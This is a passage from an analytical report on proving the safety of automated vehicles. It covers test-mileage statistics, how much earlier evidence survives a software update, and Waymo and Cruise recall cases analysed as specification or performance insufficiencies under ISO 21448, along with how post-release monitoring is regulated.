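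Much also depends on how many causes each repair removes. Suppose the 1,000 causes in the table fall into 100 groups of ten, and a repair for one cause removes its whole group. Each group then appears once in 100,000 hours, and after a million hours there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any group remains. A requirement to brake for any sizeable obstacle could cover many kinds of animal in this way. A team that adds one animal at a time would get results close to those in the original table.

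The long tail of rare faults also complicates the choice between long drives and tests of selected scenarios. Zhao and colleagues cite Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A clever scenario search may find many such faults, but repairing them would hardly change how often the car fails.

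Whether scenario tests or ordinary driving are better at finding a fault depends on where the fault lies. Suppose a team divides its tests equally among 100 scenario types, and the system has a single fault that appears in only one type of scenario. If that type makes up 0.1 per cent of real driving, the scenario tests cover it ten times as often as ordinary driving would. If it makes up 10 per cent, they cover it a tenth as often. If it is missing from the team's list, the scenario tests never cover it, though a long drive still might.

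### What evidence survives a software update?

The team that met the tanker had to decide whether its earlier kilometres still counted after the fix. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that a team relying on road testing has to start again from zero unless rigorous engineering analysis shows that the fix introduced no new fault. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the related point that the constant failure rates in the RAND calculation suit an unchanging vehicle under statistically unchanging conditions.

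In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on the same mailing list as Ladkin, Koopman (2025) suggests that updates may come weekly and that each one could invalidate earlier experience. To fit the 300,000-hour test into one week, a company would need almost 1,800 cars driving day and night.

Recordings can save some of this effort. Betschinske and colleagues report that companies commonly store the sensor data from test drives and run new software on it. A company that has validated this replay and changed only the software does not need to repeat the driving for every version. Replacing or moving the cameras can make the old recordings unsuitable. The recorded traffic also cannot react to what the new software does, so replay can show that the car would have braked for the tanker's reflection but not how the driver behind would have responded.

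Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, seek a middle ground between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state a few beliefs instead of a complete probability distribution. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs, so the resulting confidence is a lower bound.

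In their example, a car that has driven through winter now has to drive in summer, unchanged. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, and further winter driving adds little.

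Overall, the 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. This discount seems sensible, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and the crucial belief is much harder to defend for updates. Weather records can show that summer is easier, but to be 90 per cent confident that new software is no worse than the old, an assessor needs evidence about the new software, which the test was supposed to supply. The team that restricted braking at low sun believed it was improving the car, but its first attempt raised the total risk.

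A company can also release an update in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the company limits early use and safe operation then supports a cautious prediction for the next period.

Mass-market cars accumulate driving hours quickly. If the 421,078 recalled Hyundais were each driven for an hour a day, they would reach 300,000 hours within the first day and 300 million in about two years. But their owners would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

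### Two proposals for needing less driving

Werling and colleagues propose to get more out of each test by looking inside the car. In their example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate the probabilities of a miss, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

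*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A team that tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design cuts the necessary data by a factor of 100.

In one example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and the car is allowed to fail to react only once in 2 million such encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million successful trials, or 100 million hours of ordinary driving, and would support only an average estimate. According to the formula in Annex C.2, 95 per cent confidence would take about three times as many trials.

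The factor of 100 depends on the sensors failing independently. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to two sensors at once, perhaps because of heavy spray, the car's failure probability rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 encounters contain no such pedestrian, so they are too few to test whether the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis. Their framework includes a separate study of dependence, and they train the three channels on different datasets.

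Using different sensors does not protect against a missing requirement if all three channels lack it. Werling and colleagues concede that they know of no method that can be claimed to identify every hazard. They estimate that trees falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries an hour, and they accept that risk without setting a safety requirement for it. This is 0.4 per cent of the human rate in their earlier example, but 250 unidentified hazards of the same size would together equal that rate.

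Betschinske and colleagues compare ten ways to reduce road testing. Six of them show the range:

| Approach | How it saves driving | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | The team counts a more frequent event that precedes it | The team knows how often that event leads to the behaviour |
| Sequential testing | The test can continue after a failure | The team sets its hypotheses strictly enough |
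| Bayesian statistics | Knowledge of earlier cars counts as evidence | The knowledge applies to the new car |
| Extreme value analysis | The team extrapolates from near misses to collisions | Its measure of a near miss suits the danger |
| Replay of recordings | New software or a new car can use old drives | The data match what the new car's sensors would record |
| Scenario-based testing | Difficult situations get more attention | The scenarios cover what happens on the road |

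The first approach can end up saving no driving time. An emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after its software wrongly predicts a collision. Suppose only one false prediction in 100 leads to braking. The team could then tolerate 100 times as many false predictions as braking events, and confirm that rate in about 3,700 hours instead of 300,000. But the team also has to show that no more than one false prediction in 100 leads to braking. That takes about 370 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. If false predictions occur once per 1,000 hours, the team would have to drive for 370,000 hours to collect them.

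Betschinske and colleagues have proposed taking the predictions from recordings made for earlier cars, but nobody has yet established how to show that such recordings are equivalent to new ones.

Bayesian statistics can shorten the test even without new knowledge. The method starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the team believes before the test. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the event-free test takes as long as under ISO's formula. With Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, it takes 36 per cent less time at 95 per cent confidence, because that prior puts more weight on rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the first prior until the field agrees on how to include expert knowledge. That seems right for a safety case.

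Extreme value analysis is one of the approaches they consider most worth pursuing. Åsljung and colleagues used it to predict collision rates from near misses in ordinary driving. Their predictions agreed with accident statistics, and the method needed far less driving than a test that relies on having no collisions. However, the predictions varied with how closeness to a collision was measured.

Simulation would save the most driving if a team could show that it gives the right failure rate. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, near misses occur in 17 of 500 scenarios on the road (3.4 per cent) and 45 of 2,000 in a simulator (2.25 per cent). These rates are too far apart for the simulator to pass their check, but it passes after an improvement. The check works poorly for rare failures because, if the road sample contains none, a simulator that also produces none looks accurate even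 when the same danger is missing from both.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches is both fully worked out and broadly accepted, and that none can replace road testing entirely. The draft of ISO/TS 5083 that they cite suggests that level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current level 2 systems. They add, citing Kalra and Paddock among others, that a target for higher levels would be infeasible if it were derived in the same way as for level 2.

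## What have automated cars on public roads revealed about missing requirements?

Some missing requirements are discovered only after a company puts its cars on public roads. Driverless taxis reveal them most clearly because no driver is there to compensate for gaps in the specification. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo provides so many examples partly because its fleet is large and it must describe each recall to NHTSA, so the number of examples does not show that its cars are worse than others. Amazon's Zoox also recalled its robotaxi software, in July 2026, because smoke could confuse the cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

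Neither the companies nor the regulators sort these incidents into the categories of ISO 21448. The classifications that follow are inferences from their descriptions.

The best-known early case is from 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is more instructive about specifications. A human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise explained in its recall filing that the collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was.

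The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which was a performance insufficiency. The car then did what its designers had specified for a side impact, and the specification apparently did not require it to check first that nobody was trapped underneath. If so, the specification was insufficient too. Cruise never reopened its driverless service, so nobody learned how well the fix would have worked.

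### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to drive through, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the defect in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), writing that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water.

The triggering condition was deep water on a higher-speed road, and the cause was probably a specification insufficiency. The sensors had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have helped. The car needed a requirement to stop unless it could establish that the water was shallow enough to drive through. A performance insufficiency may have contributed if the car was already required to stop for impassable water but underestimated the depth, though Waymo does not mention such an error.

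Waymo acted the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. ISO 21448 calls these limits on where and when the cars drive restricting the function. They can work quickly because nobody has to rewrite the driving software, but they help only if somebody can predict the flood. A burst water main on a dry day would produce the same triggering condition without appearing in any weather forecast.

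Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed. NHTSA acknowledged the interim measure but told the company to describe the recall remedy in an amended report.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo passing such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

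Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software contained features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and would then drive on to get out of the way even though the bus was still signalling.

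These features had existed for some time but, according to Waymo, caused the problem only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, cars that met a school bus sometimes calculated that they were obstructing a priority vehicle.

The triggering condition was therefore a signalling school bus combined with the car's calculation that it was in somebody's way. Some of these calculations were presumably wrong, which would be a performance insufficiency in the prediction software. But the specification was insufficient even if they were right, because a car should stay put while children are crossing, whether or not it is holding up the bus. Two sensible requirements conflicted, and the one that protected children did not take priority. Using the rulebooks that Censi and colleagues developed, somebody would have had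 to rank the two requirements, but could still have ranked them wrongly.

The case also shows how an update can activate an old specification insufficiency without changing the requirement itself. Engineers who tested only the accuracy of the new prediction software might have seen an improvement and approved the update.

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring recorded the event, the first that the company later attributed to this behaviour. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the reason. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles to give priority to staying stopped for a school bus. The company knew of 12 police citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

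*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports five incidents that came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. An article in the records of the Oregon Legislature quotes a school transport official who lent Waymo seven buses from different makers for four hours of software tests with two cars. The official said that "another two or three violations" followed.

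The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, describes a later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from elsewhere, the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

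The triggering condition in this incident was instead a person's wrong answer. The car had already responded correctly, so the November fix was irrelevant. A single mistaken reply could override the car's correct response, which suggests another missing requirement. The designers could have required a second opinion before a car moves off in front of what looks like a school bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had been adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is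 encouraging, but those eight months include the summer holidays, and police do not cite every violation.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Videos showed several Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

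Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests to remote assistants to confirm their choice before moving. With so many lights out at once, these requests formed a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

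A queue can build quickly even when the assistants work at their usual speed and no car has a fault. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

The triggering condition was the large number of dark signals, since one dark signal caused little trouble. The main cause was a specification insufficiency in the service as a whole. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and the requests had worked in smaller power cuts. The design evidently relied on cars not all needing help at the same time. Under ISO 21448, assumptions about neighbouring systems are part of the specification, so the standard can cover this mistake, but an engineer who examined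 one car at a time would probably not find it.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society similarly notes that some robotaxis in the jams were blocking others, so particular cars might have had to be freed first. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car independently.

Whether this counts under ISO 21448 depends on how hazardous behaviour is defined, and that definition is missing. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anybody, but it can delay a fire engine. Waymo paused its service and had its cars park, partly to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

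For the longer term, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. Fewer requests would shorten the queue, and the mistaken "No" in Austin about three weeks later shows that requests carry their own risk. But without a request, there is one less way to detect a car's mistake.

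It is hard to tell from ordinary operation whether the fix would work in a larger emergency. Koopman told Insurance Journal in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake might damage roads and cut the data connection as well as the power, and then the cars would get no answer at all.

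### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's difficulty with roadworks on freeways is the most telling case of 2026, because the company recalled its cars, changed the software and then saw the same behaviour again. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix failed to recognise a ramp closure sign on 11 April and drove into planned roadworks, and five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures.

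On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into neighbouring lanes that were closed for ongoing construction. According to Waymo's filing, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, decided on a recall in June and began installing new software in 3,871 vehicles.

The words "and/or" cover both kinds of functional insufficiency. If a car did not recognise the cones as a closure, although it was required to, it had a performance insufficiency. If it recognised them and drove through anyway to avoid, say, a slow lorry, its priorities were wrong, which is a specification insufficiency. Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities by requiring the cars to recognise roadworks better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also required them to slow down when they detected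 that they might be in a construction zone, which reduces the danger even when recognition is uncertain.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more cars did so on 9 November. None of the eleven incidents involved a collision or an injury. The hazardous behaviour was the same as in May, but it is unclear whether it had the same cause.

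In the same week, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on another freeway by driving slowly across all the lanes. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Overtaking is acceptable for most slow vehicles, but a car needs a separate requirement for one that is meant to keep traffic behind it, and it must also be able to recognise that vehicle.

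California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless services there, banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman says that "recurring incursions" into roadworks came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles but had no final fix by the end of November, so for now its remedy is to stay off the freeways. On the same day as that recall, it issued another for cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected that software.

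The incidents also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 entries into closed lanes counted here happening on three days. Waymo's cars share the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to make the same mistake until somebody keeps the fleet away from the site, whereas a second human driver may well read the cones correctly. The test calculations in Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 assume that harmful events occur independently, which is a poor description of such a fleet.

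### How the fleet compares with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers do. Two reviews of the research, in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), describe the main comparisons:

| Evidence | Miles without a driver | Compared with | Result for Waymo |
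|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates, adjusted for road type and under-reporting | 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury; 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes |
| Crash reports, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human crash rates for eleven types of crash | Largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at junctions |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers, adjusted for postal area | 88% fewer claims for property damage; 92% fewer for injury |
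| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance | 86% fewer claims for property damage; 90% fewer for injury |

Waymo reported 170.7 million miles driven by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. Rivers mentions a newer Waymo figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Comparing Waymo with recent cars is especially useful because part of its advantage over the average driver could come from having newer vehicles. The remaining advantage is large, and two different kinds of data support it. However, Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, and the results depend on a fair estimate of how often people would crash on the same streets. The results also provide little evidence about deaths. US drivers are involved in roughly one or two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so even an ordinary human fleet might have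 had none in 56.7 million miles.

The figures also come from earlier software, on the roads where Waymo drove at the time. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after the period of these studies, so good results on city streets are weak evidence about how its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crashes. This requires no mileage data and includes every company that files crash reports in the United States, but it cannot give a crash rate. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them at junctions and 10 in car parks. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 20 crashes, with 3 at junctions and 5 in car parks. Car parks account for 25 per cent of the fleet's crashes but only 10 per cent of the human drivers', even though the fleet has half as many crashes there. The fleet is safer than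 the human drivers in car parks, but its engineers would still do well to ask why its advantage is smaller there than elsewhere, and one possible reason is a missing requirement.

### Safe on average, with requirements missing

Robotaxis can be much safer than human drivers even if missing requirements cause a large share of their crashes, because they do not get drunk, fall asleep or read messages. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 90 of them due to speeding, alcohol, tiredness or distraction. Over the same distance, robotaxis avoid all 90 and five of the other ten, but missing requirements cause five new crashes of a kind that people rarely have. The robotaxis then have ten crashes, 90 per cent fewer than the human drivers, and half of the ten come from missing requirements.

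Many failures, such as those behind the school-bus citations, do not enter the crash statistics because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so twelve citations in roughly seven weeks come to about one per 1.2 million miles.

Even if some of these violations had caused injuries, the overall injury rate would barely have changed. Suppose one in 100 had injured a child, which is one injury per 120 million miles. If human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, they have 360 over that distance, and a fleet with an 80 per cent lower rate has 72. The child's injury would raise the fleet's total to 73. An analyst could not detect that difference, but the parents at that bus stop would be unlikely to accept a low average rate as a justification.

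One could argue that regulators should therefore worry less about individual failures. In Austin, six vehicles passed the stopped bus in January 2026, and five were other passenger vehicles. Waymo cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries when it announced the school-bus recall, and its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. If regulators took the whole fleet off the road for every such failure, people might travel with more dangerous drivers instead.

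This is a good argument against banning robotaxis altogether, but a weak one against requiring a fix, because Waymo could correct the priority of its rules in a few weeks without giving up its other advantages. A failure that recurs under the same conditions can also concentrate risk on particular people, such as children who board at the same stop every morning or road workers behind the same cones. Under ISO 21448, a good average does not excuse such a risk. California's regulator seems to have reasoned similarly, since it banned freeway driving after incidents that involved no collisions but let Waymo keep using other roads.

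### What the law requires after release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to monitor for new problems after release, but the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Countries that apply the regulation can approve a car with such a system for sale only if the manufacturer meets it. The regulation's original text requires the system's assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the 2019 ISO/PAS 21448, but does not directly require the manufacturer to comply with either.

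The regulation makes something like ISO's loop compulsory. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents, manage potential "safety-relevant gaps" that emerge once cars are in service, and be able to update the cars. They must report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. Because the rule covers gaps as well as incidents, a missing requirement can be reportable before it has caused a collision.

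Germany regulates driverless vehicles through its Road Traffic Act and a 2022 ordinance. Putze and colleagues noted that the ordinance's safety assessment accepts compliance with ISO 21448. The Act requires the vehicle's owner to store data when certain events occur, including accidents, near-accidents and unplanned evasive manoeuvres, and to give the data to the federal motor authority on request. A car that waits in front of an ambulance might not produce any such event.

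EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, to monitor the vehicles in service and to report safety-relevant occurrences. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has also drafted rules for automated driving systems in general and set June 2026 as its target for adopting them. The drafts combine an audit of the manufacturer, a safety case, tests, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

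In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government does not approve an automated driving system before release. Companies must report certain crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. After a Waymo vehicle hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation that includes the car's intended behaviour in school zones, so it is examining the specification as well as whether the car followed it.

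The order concerns crashes, so it would not normally reveal that a car had passed a school bus or entered a closed lane without hitting anything. Recall law can cover these cases, but only after someone concludes that they amount to a safety defect. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first school-bus event on 22 September 2025. The company decided on a recall 71 days later, when every car already had the new software.

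| Rule | Monitoring in service | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Required of the manufacturer | Critical incidents, including potential safety-relevant gaps |
| German Road Traffic Act | The owner stores data on specified events | Data on request |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Required of the manufacturer | Safety-relevant occurrences |
| US Standing General Order | The order prescribes no monitoring process | Specified crashes |
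| US recall rules | The rules for recall reports prescribe none | Safety defects, with a description of the remedy |

The European and UN rules come closer to requiring reports of new hazards, but they also depend on manufacturers recognizing those hazards. A manufacturer that has never heard of rescue alleys will not report that its cars block them. The American rules leave more to outsiders. Schools with bus cameras, a television station and a motorist filming on the freeway all helped to expose Waymo's problems. California can go further through its licensing powers. The DMV's freeway ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, so a new software release alone will not be enough this time.
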